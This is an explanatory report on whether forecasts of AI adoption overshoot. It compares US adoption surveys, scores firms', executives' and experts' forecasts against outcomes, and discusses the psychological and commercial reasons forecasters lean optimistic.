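# Why forecasts of AI adoption overshoot, and how far diffusion models correct them

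## What an adoption forecast predicts and how adoption is measured

An AI adoption forecast estimates how many people or firms will be using AI by some future date. Consultancies, investors, governments and companies that sell AI make these forecasts and use them to decide how much to spend on data centres or when to expect productivity gains. Critics often complain that the forecasts overshoot, putting adoption higher or earlier than it turns out to be, although some undershoot. They usually propose correcting the forecasts with either a diffusion model or a reference class. A diffusion model is an equation for how a new product spreads, and the Bass model is the best known. A reference class is a set of comparable past cases, such as earlier financial technology, whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate.

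Testing whether forecasts of AI adoption overshoot, and how far diffusion models correct them, requires a measure of actual adoption. Published figures for the United States at the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%.

Some of that spread comes from loose use of words. Adoption here means the point at which a person or firm starts using a technology, by a stated definition of use. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Intensity of use is how much an adopter uses the technology. A firm where one clerk occasionally asks a chatbot to shorten an email and a firm that runs its whole help desk on AI may both count as adopters, but the second uses AI much more intensively.

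### Capability, sale, use and output

Forecasts often treat four separate events as one. In customer service, for example, a model may answer customers' questions well in a test. A vendor may then sell a product that contains the model, and some call centres may buy it and put it to work. Output changes only if those call centres then handle more calls per worker. Years can pass between one event and the next, and each can happen without the next one following. A forecaster who reasons from test results may therefore be right about what the model can do but wrong about the later events.

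ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days of its release by OpenAI in late 2022. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.7% of US businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, when the Census Bureau began asking them about it. By the end of February 2024, the share was 5.4%.

The step from use to output can be just as slow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), describes a similar pattern in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten reported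 regular AI use somewhere in their organisation, but 37% credited AI with any gain in operating profit. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks these surveys, calls widespread adoption "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a broader economic effect. Heavy use by a few firms can change total output even if most firms don't use AI, and light use by most firms can leave it unchanged.

### The S-curve and its ceiling

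Diffusion usually follows an S-curve. At first few people know of the technology and fewer trust it, so adoption grows slowly. It speeds up once there are enough early adopters for others to see and copy. The curve levels off when most people who would ever want the technology have it. The Bass model describes this pattern with an equation.

The curve flattens at its ceiling, the number or share of potential users who will ever adopt. If 25% of firms used AI today, diffusion would be nearly over with a ceiling of 30%, but most of the growth would lie ahead with a ceiling of 90%. The early part of the curve can look much the same in both cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt) reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the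 personal computer or the internet. This is evidence of a steep start, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is.

The ceiling also depends on how use is defined. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their business. A barber may be right that AI does not apply to cutting hair, and would then not count toward the ceiling for AI used in producing goods and services. But the same barber could use AI for appointment reminders and accounts, and so would count toward the ceiling for AI used in any part of the business. Firms can also change their minds as products improve.

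### Three surveys at the end of 2025

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three American surveys from the last weeks of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), Census Bureau | About 20,000 businesses in each two-week round | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
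| Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) | 5,000 to 6,000 individuals | Generative AI for the respondent's own job | 41% of the workforce |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), Atlanta Fed | 1,032 executives | Any of seven kinds of AI technology, including robotics and machine learning | 78% of the workforce is at firms that use AI |

All three could be accurate. BTOS gives every firm equal weight, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so its figure mostly reflects small firms. The SBU figure weights each firm by its number of employees, and the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees account for 56% of workers. If 40% of those large firms and 17% of all other firms used AI, about 17% of firms would use AI, but about 30% of workers would be at firms that use it.

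The actual effect of weighting is about that size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds an adoption rate of 18% in BTOS answers from November 2025 to January 2026, and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting closes about 14 points of the 60-point gap between BTOS and the SBU. Allen thought that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis were probably the biggest reason the surveys differ. That may well be right for the gap between BTOS and the RPS, which samples workers and so leans towards large employers. But weighting seems to account for the smaller part of the gap between BTOS and the SBU.

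Some of the remaining difference comes from who answers the survey. The Census Bureau reaches firms mostly through a business email address, and when it tested the questions in 2023, some respondents worked in accounting and knew little about their company's technical plans. Respondents can answer "do not know," and the Bureau keeps those answers in the total. In late 2025 they made up 10% to 11% of responses, and dropping them would raise the measured adoption rate from 18% to about 20%. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are best placed to know what their firms use. Allen points out that executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would raise the SBU figure. Workers sometimes use AI without telling their managers, though Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference.

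Question wording accounts for more of the difference between the surveys. An executive whose warehouse has a robot can truthfully answer yes to the SBU question even if the company uses no generative AI. When Allen counts only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the SBU figure falls from 78% to 54%. That is much closer to the RPS's 41%, and some gap is expected because not everyone at a firm that uses a chatbot uses it personally. The BTOS counts only AI use in the past two weeks, and Allen suspects that years of answering a stricter question have taught its respondents to report only substantial use.

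Even a single survey of workers can yield several adoption rates. In the November 2025 RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week.

### The rewording of November 2025

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this stricter question to capture significant use, and Bonney and colleagues accepted that the answers might miss incidental use and AI inside other companies' software. By late 2025 the share saying yes had reached about 10%, according to the economist Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. Ramp, which handles corporate spending for other businesses, had been arguing for nearly a year that the official figure was implausibly low, as it recalls in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp publishes a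 competing index, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the Bureau's next step gave the argument some support.

In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use "in any of its business functions". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording includes simple tasks such as drafting emails. Reported use nearly doubled, to about 18%.

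Hardly any of that rise can have been new adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown halted collection from 1 October to 13 November, so roughly two months separate the last answers to the old question from the first answers to the new one. The old measure had grown by 3.9 percentage points over the year to September. At that pace, it would have grown by less than one point in two months, but the jump was about eight points.

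An analyst also can't join the two series with a single multiplier. Allen calculates that the new wording raised reported AI use by 47% in professional services, where it was already common, and by 159% in manufacturing. This difference makes sense if many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the production line. The correction for the whole economy therefore depends on the mix of industries and on how office use and production use have grown since.

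A short series can make a dip look like the top of the S-curve, even when the survey question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It used BTOS data, which showed the rate for firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The programmer Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new wording, the rate for large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Because of the break in the series, it is not certain that the summer dip was noise, but adoption had plainly not peaked.

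### Levels in autumn 2026

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table kept by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the latest BTOS figure as 25.0% of firms for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, compared with 17.3% a year earlier. The Bureau changed its question again on 19 October. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", adds that this was formerly AI, and gives a new list of examples. The change follows an order President Trump signed in late September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The national rate was 24.6% in the last round with the old name and 24.2% in the first with the new one. Renaming the technology seems to have affected the rate far less than the earlier change from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions".

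Use is higher among workers. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the RPS put it at 45.2% in May, up from 40.7% six months earlier, and that generative AI took up 6.3% of all working hours. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), written for the polling company Gallup, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing since they took up AI at work, but that most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Surveys of individuals differ on whether use at work is still growing. According to the Stanford lab, Gallup and the RPS show it still rising towards 50%, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall.

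Ramp's index uses payments instead of survey answers, counting a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product through Ramp. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives 56.8% for October 2026, more than twice the BTOS rate. The index covers only Ramp's customers, but the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarises the September figure as more than half "of all businesses". The St. Louis Fed does warn that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The index can also overstate use, since a firm may pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely open.

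Ramp has recently turned to measuring how intensively businesses use AI because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using it "is rapidly approaching 100%". That is a bold forecast. The index rose one percentage point in October, and at that rate it would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%, even if the curve never flattened. There is still a strong case for measuring intensity, because an adoption rate counts light and heavy users equally. Kharazian puts the median firm's AI spending at $16.32 per employee per month. The median among the top 1% of firms is about $10,200, and that 1% accounts for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic.

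### Judging a forecast

A 2024 forecast that half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2026 would be correct by Ramp's index but twice too high by BTOS. If the forecast had instead been that half of all workers would be employed at firms that use AI, the SBU figure would have confirmed it a year early. A forecast can be judged wrong only if it states a quantity, a population and a date. This one states the population and the date but doesn't define what counts as using AI.

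A precise forecast can be hard to score if the measure changes before the forecast date. A summer 2025 forecast that the BTOS rate would be 11% in December was probably close to right about the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services. The published figure was 18%, which makes the forecast look like a large undershoot. The fair test would be the old survey question, but the Census Bureau stopped asking it in November 2025.

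## How accurate forecasts of AI adoption have been

Firms in the BTOS report whether they use AI now and whether they expect to be using it in six months. Each round's forecast can therefore be checked against the use firms report six months later. Both rounds define AI use the same way, unless they fall on either side of the November 2025 rewording, so the comparison avoids most of the problems that make other adoption forecasts hard to score.

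### Firms' forecasts of their own use

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compared firms' expected and actual AI use for 2023 to 2026. They found that adoption at first grew more slowly than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate, a pattern they call a learning curve. According to the BEA's summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the average gap between expected and actual use was within 2 percentage points, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

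Until late 2025, only 4% to 10% of firms used AI, so a gap of 2 points could amount to a fifth or even half of the whole rate. It could also exceed the growth that firms were trying to predict. At the end of February 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI, and firms' answers implied a rate of about 6.6% by early autumn. The Federal Reserve (2026) gives growth of 3.9 points, or 68%, for the year before the rewording, which implies a rate of about 5.7% in September 2024. Firms missed by less than one point, but the rate rose by only about 0.3 points instead of the 1.2 they expected, so a forecast of no change would have been closer.

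According to the trade publication TechInformed, the working paper found that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with the published national rate, which rose by almost half between September 2023 and the end of February 2024. Highfill and Samuels may have averaged the survey rounds or the industries differently. The 2024 figures support their finding of an early overshoot, but its size is uncertain.

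Firms' forecasts were much more accurate in 2025. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared each forecast with the actual rate six months later. Expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until it sped up at the start of 2025. Extending the old trend would have missed that change, so firms evidently knew something about their own plans that past adoption rates did not show. In early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the rate at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve note.

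Firms' forecasts were also close across the following winter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Since then, firms have underestimated their AI use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports from Goldman Sachs's adoption tracker that the latest BTOS rate, 25.0%, is 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months earlier. Firms had expected adoption to rise two or three points since the spring, but it rose four or five.

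Part of this undershoot may exist because firms that answer "do not know" don't count as expected users, though some of them later adopt AI. Firms now forecast an adoption rate of 28.2% by about May 2027. Businesses with over 250 employees expect their rate to rise by roughly ten points, from 40.7% in early October to more than half by then.

The industries that already used AI heavily tended to underestimate how much their use would grow. In November 2025 Goldschlag found that professional services and finance expected their adoption rates to rise by about 3 points in six months, while education, wholesale trade and manufacturing expected rises of 5 or 6. TechInformed reports that professional services and finance both grew faster than they had predicted. But some of the difference between industries is noise. Goldschlag puts the standard error of an industry's rate at 1 to 3 points, which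 is as large as many of the predicted rises.

Accurate totals can also hide many individual mistakes. If one company plans to use AI but gives up, and another has no plans but starts anyway, the two errors cancel out. The forecasts also looked only six months ahead. In December 2025, 18% of firms used AI and 21% expected to use it within six months. If all the current users expected to continue, six-sevenths of the firms in that forecast were already using AI. Current use is much less of a guide to adoption five years ahead, and Highfill and Samuels's results don't show that firms could forecast that far accurately.

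### Executives' forecasts

The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 seem to have underestimated AI adoption. At the time, 69% of firms used AI, and 75% of executives expected their firms to be using it within three years. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, reports that 78% of firms already use AI in the October 2026 revision of the paper. The survey now covers seven countries instead of four, but the added countries include Mexico and South Africa, where the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds the lowest use, so the wider coverage probably didn't raise the figure.

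Executives still expect little further growth in AI use. According to the Stanford lab, a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years, and firms in most of the seven countries expect their use of generative AI to fall. Given how the last forecast turned out, these expectations look too low.

The executives' forecasts of AI's effects were much bolder. Nine in ten had seen no effect so far, but on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

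This contrast between past and future is not a measured forecast error, though it is often read as a sign of overshoot. Yotzov and colleagues did not ask these executives three years earlier what they expected, so there is no old forecast to score, and the new one can't be scored until about the end of 2028. In the October revision, executives credit AI with adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth so far and expect 0.6 points a year from now on. A tripling is possible if firms need time to reorganise before they benefit from AI, but executives who were merely optimistic would give the same answer.

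Even the gains to date are in dispute. In the survey that the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* accompanies, finance chiefs credited AI with a 1.8% productivity gain in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The 2025 figure is nine times the annual gain in the international survey. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy has been small so far.

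Economists' ten-year forecasts differ even more. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity, or about 16% over a decade. They also cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% over the same period to total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The estimates use different measures, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

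Highfill and Samuels tested whether AI had delivered what firms hoped for. They took firms' reasons for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 from the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey and compared them with later data on each industry's inputs and output. Industries where firms relatively often wanted AI to expand their range of goods or services later had faster productivity growth. Industries where firms wanted to automate work showed no significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth. Only about 3% of firms used AI at the time, so the industry-wide figures mostly reflect firms that didn't, and Highfill and Samuels call the link between motives and results murky.

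### What users expected of AI agents

*Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trial evidence on how the measured gains from AI agents compare with what people predicted. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. The paper's leading example is a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. They predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%.

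Afterwards the developers still believed AI had saved them 20%. In a study of 252 doctors in the same review, 86.5% thought an AI note-taker had cut the time they spent on documentation, but doctors who perceived a saving were no more likely than the others to have saved any. These results cast doubt on any survey in which people estimate how much AI has helped them, including the surveys of executives.

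Participants in another trial in the review underestimated the gain from AI. Freelance developers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster, with a wide margin of error from 21% to 89%. The participants had guessed a gain of only about 35%. Lobentanzer attributes the contrast with METR's trial to the type of work, because a small, self-contained task suits the tool, whereas an expert maintaining a large, familiar program spends much of the time checking and correcting its output.

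METR's trial also used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since. In February 2026, METR said that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that it could not measure the gain reliably, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The trial is still good evidence that users misjudge their own gains, but it is a poor guide to what the tools can do now.

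The medical evidence leans more clearly towards overshoot. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, saved five minutes per encounter on average. In a study of 99 clinicians, documentation fell from 5.3 minutes per patient to about 4.5, a saving of 46 seconds, and time spent on records after hours went up. A five-minute saving would have eliminated almost all of the original documentation time. A randomised trial of 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles found no significant effect from DAX and a 9.5% cut in note-writing time from a competitor, Nabla.

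Doctors in the Los Angeles trial used the tools in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those with access never used them. The share of doctors using Abridge, another such product, rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, while the share of notes written with it rose from 5% to 15%. A forecast could have been right about how many doctors would adopt Abridge but several times too high on the time saved, if it assumed that adopters would use it at every visit.

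Lobentanzer describes the gap as consistent in direction, but the Copilot trial contradicts this. He does not describe a systematic search for studies, and his review ends by recommending a planning tool from his own laboratory. Two of his starkest cases are not agents either. The health-records company Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning model, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, but an outside check on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. IBM reported that its Watson cancer adviser agreed with specialists in up to 96% of lung cancer cases, but a Korean study found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer. Neither company's test results carried over to other hospitals or, in Watson's case, to another cancer.

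### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. As of 2026, hospitals are still training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them in 2025, about 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that same year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

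Hinton's forecast about radiologists was partly right. AI can match or beat them on some narrow image-reading tasks, and many departments use it. But radiologists also choose which scans to order, talk to other doctors and patients, and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton predicted how many radiologists a hospital would need from what a model can do, and that prediction was wrong.

The robotaxi forecasts were about supply. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. General Motors planned a driverless taxi service in big cities for 2019 and gave up its robotaxi business in 2024. Ford planned a similar service for 2021 and closed its self-driving venture in 2022.

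Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. It now carries paying passengers in several American cities and had about 2,500 cars at the end of 2025. Driverless taxis therefore arrived years after most of the predicted dates, and with thousands of cars instead of a million.

Hinton's and Musk's remarks are famous because they were so wrong. They are examples of how a forecast can fail, but they aren't evidence of how often forecasts fail.

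### Forecasts that fell short

The online forecasting site Good Judgment Open hosted a question from *The Economist*, *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate*, about the April 2026 figure in Ramp's index of business AI use. According to the question's background note, growth had stalled in the second half of 2025. On 3 February 2026 the crowd gave a 23% chance to a rate below 45%, 31% to one between 45% and 50%, and 25% to one between 50% and 55%. That puts its median forecast at just over 49%, up from about 47% a month earlier.

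Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports an adoption rate of 50.6%. The crowd's forecast was slightly too low, and its earlier forecasts were lower still. But the crowd had given a 46% chance to a rate of 50% or more, so the result was well within what it considered likely. Forecasters who expected the stall in adoption to continue did worse than those who expected growth to resume.

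Forecasts of AI companies' revenue missed by far more. In February 2025 nine people on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2025). Their median was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The organisation Sage put the actual figure for December at $30.5 billion, about two-thirds above the median. Nine forecasters are too few to represent informed opinion in general, but Carollo and colleagues also describe the growth of companies that make AI models as extremely fast.

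AI revenue can grow faster than adoption because most of it comes from the few firms that spend heavily. A forecaster who predicted the number of business customers perfectly could still have missed most of the revenue growth.

Experts have also underestimated what AI models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a study in which both specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension.

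*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a standing panel of experts that the institute now runs. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but an expert who saw a 40% chance of it not happening even by 2040 can hardly have expected it within about a year.

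Murphy and colleagues add that the panel's forecasts are far below those of AI company heads, and that the experts disagree widely with one another. A forecaster who expected faster change than most of the panel may have been much more accurate than the median.

### Which quantities overshoot

The table compares the forecasts that have come due with their outcomes. It also includes the executives' three-year forecast, which is not yet due, because the adoption rate has already passed it.

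| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, autumn 2024 (BTOS) | 6.6% | About 5.7% | Overshoot |
| US firms using AI, mid-2025 (BTOS) | About 9% | In line | Close |
| US firms using AI, spring 2026 (BTOS) | Just over 20% | Just over 21% | Close, slightly low |
| US firms using AI, November 2026 (BTOS) | 22.7% | 25.0% | Undershoot |
| Firms using AI, international executive survey | 75% within three years | 78% within about a year | Undershoot |
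| Ramp index, April 2026 | About 49% | 50.6% | Close, slightly low |
| Experienced developers' time per task with AI | 24% less | 19% more | Overshoot |
| Freelance developers' speed on a simple task with AI | About 35% faster | 55.8% faster | Undershoot |
| Doctors' time saved per patient by DAX Copilot | 5 minutes | About 46 seconds in one study | Overshoot |
| AI outperforming radiologists, ending the need to train them | By 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Hospitals still train them | Overshoot |
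| Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Over a million | None | Overshoot |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $18.2 billion a year | $30.5 billion a year | Undershoot |
| AI benchmark scores | Experts' estimates | Higher | Undershoot |
| AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | 2026 | Undershoot |

Forecasts overshoot most often when they predict the effects of adopting AI, such as time saved or workers no longer needed, because those effects depend on how people do their jobs as well as on the software. The robotaxi forecasts failed for a related reason, since a taxi service needs vehicles, permits and a safety record in each city. Forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low. Both can rise before a typical firm changes how it works, because a laboratory can raise a score by itself and a few heavy users can supply most of the revenue.

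Firms' forecasts of their own AI use six months ahead were too high in 2024, fairly accurate in 2025 and have since been too low, so the claim that adoption forecasts overshoot is out of date at that horizon. There is little evidence on longer-range forecasts, because few made before 2023 defined AI use precisely enough to score, and the target dates of newer ones, such as those for shopping by AI agents, have not yet arrived.

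## Why forecasters lean towards optimism

Firms can predict fairly well whether they will be using AI in six months, but forecasts five or ten years ahead need another method. Analysts usually estimate the size of a market, assume what share the new technology will take by some future year, and connect today's sales to that endpoint with a constant growth rate. Each step depends on judgement, and several things push that judgement upwards.

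### How analysts build a forecast

Suppose an analyst is forecasting sales of AI note-taking software to dentists in a country with 200,000 dental practices. The analyst thinks each practice could pay $3,000 a year, which makes the market worth $600 million a year. The analyst then assumes that 40% of practices will have the software by 2032, which gives annual sales of $240 million. Sales in 2026 are $20 million, so they would have to grow twelvefold in six years, or by 51% a year, to match the forecast.

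The growth rate follows directly from the share the analyst assumed. With an assumed share of 20%, the same calculation would have given 35% a year. A constant rate also has no ceiling, so at 51% a year, sales would exceed the value of the entire market in 2035.

Commercial forecasts divide the market into more segments but follow the same logic. New Space Economy's *Understanding The Methodology Behind General Market Analysis* (2026) describes two methods. Bottom-up analysts add up estimated demand for each product in each region. Top-down analysts start from a larger parent market and narrow it using assumed penetration rates, a method they use heavily for new products. Forecasts therefore rely most on assumed penetration rates where there is the least data to check them.

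The market size also depends partly on the analyst's choices. If a manufacturer sells through a reseller, an analyst who adds up both firms' revenue counts the same product twice. When a company buys an office suite that includes an AI assistant, the analyst must decide how much of the price counts as AI revenue. Analysts often base that estimate on interviews with people in the industry. According to Research Rockstar, a market-research blog, analyst firms ask computer makers how many machines they expect to ship. Analysts usually send the draft to outside experts, who can catch an adoption rate that is too high, but experts from the same industry may be optimistic too.

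Forecasts can become very large when growth compounds over many years. In a much-quoted example, the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, projects that the AI market will grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. That implies growth of about 38% a year. At 30% a year, the market would reach $2.6 trillion in 2033. At 38%, it grows by $1.3 trillion in the final year alone, about seven times its total size in 2023.

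UNCTAD took its figures from online market research reports and warns that they may include some double counting, because AI overlaps with the other technologies it covers. UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) announced the result, describing AI as "on course to become a $4.8 trillion global market by 2033". Even if revenue reached that level, it would be weak evidence of how many firms use AI.

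An analyst using this arithmetic could just as easily assume too small a share as too large a one, so the optimism must have another source.

### Reading capability as adoption

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong because he reasoned from capability alone. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined forecasts open to the same mistake. Each year, the editors of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* pick ten technologies that they expect to have a profound effect on the economy. Funk looked up sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Four had sales above $10 billion, while 14 had less than $100 million. Seven were so vague that he could find no market data.

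Funk blames the editors' reliance on university researchers, who tend to judge a technology by the science behind it. Picks such as glycomics and T-rays sound more like research fields than products. Funk's $10 billion threshold is high, and an important component can earn little itself. But he was also generous in places, such as when he credited the magazine with the whole big-data market because it had picked data mining.

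Forecasts limited to what a technology can do have a much better record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a product on sale or equipment in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kott and Perconti did not ask how widely armies had adopted the technologies, because that depends on wars and politics as well as engineering.

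The gap between 76% and Funk's four in 40 suggests that a good record in forecasting capability is weak evidence for a forecast of adoption. The two studies cover different technologies, so the gap doesn't measure how often a working technology fails to sell.

### Trusting what people say they will do

Forecasters often take the assumed share from surveys of buying plans. Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre (1987), in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing*, found that validation studies supported using such surveys for short-range forecasts, although people's stated intentions to buy were biased. The paper also suggests that people can struggle to predict their own behaviour in a situation they have never experienced, which is a particular problem for new technology.

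Whether a survey of firms' plans overshoots actual adoption depends partly on how many firms adopt without having planned to. Suppose 10% of firms intend to adopt AI within six months, and half of them do so. If 5% of the remaining firms also adopt it, new adopters make up 9.5% of all firms, close to the 10% the survey implied. If only 2% of the remaining firms do, the total is 6.8% and the survey overshoots. If 10% do, the total is 14% and the survey undershoots.

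This could explain why American firms overestimated their use of AI in 2024 and underestimated it in 2026. As AI improved and became part of ordinary office software, more firms probably started using it without having planned to. Survey answers are therefore likely to overstate adoption while a technology is unfamiliar and hard to adopt without planning to, but they are not inherently optimistic.

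### The inside view and the planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two ways to make a prediction. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as the product's features and the sales plan. One who takes the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. The inside view tends to produce the planning fallacy, in which people expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took about 56.

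Forecasts of adoption are prone to the same error because adoption needs many steps to go well. A firm may have to approve a budget, pass a security review, connect the software to its records, train its staff and persuade them to keep using it. If each of these five steps has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only about a third. A forecaster who considers each step separately can find each one likely and still be far too optimistic about the whole.

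Recent success also encourages optimism. *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts* (2014) compares financial analysts' long-term growth forecasts for companies with what happened between 1981 and 2011. Analysts overestimated growth at most firms for most of the period, and they always overestimated it by more for fast-growing firms than for cheap, unfashionable ones. The paper finds some evidence that technological advances set off such optimism. If so, analysts are most likely to overshoot when a new technology is doing well.

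Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, doubts that honest optimism is the main cause of bad forecasts. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) he argues that if optimism were the only problem, people would have learned from their mistakes and forecasts would have become more accurate over time, but they have not. He also notes that forecasters don't name optimism as a main cause of their errors, though he accepts that they may be unaware of their own optimism.

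His argument is weaker for forecasts of new technology. People learn from mistakes only if they find out about them, and a forecaster may have changed jobs before a ten-year forecast can be checked. Funk suggests that long time frames may have kept *Technology Review*'s editors from getting such feedback.

### The incentives of those who forecast

Flyvbjerg's alternative explanation is strategic misrepresentation, in which forecasters knowingly give too favourable a forecast to win approval or money. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), he argues that honest optimism explains errors best where political and organisational pressure is low, and less well where that pressure is high.

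Companies forecasting sales of their own products face that kind of pressure. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1967 survey of 16 companies by Tull, in which the median error in forecasts for new products was 26% and the median bias was about 22% on the optimistic side. The survey is old and small, but it suggests that most of the error was optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues also surveyed 21 marketing practitioners, 44% of whom said that forecasts in their organisation were subject to politics. Managers might alter a forecast to motivate staff, for example, or because someone's pay depended on it.

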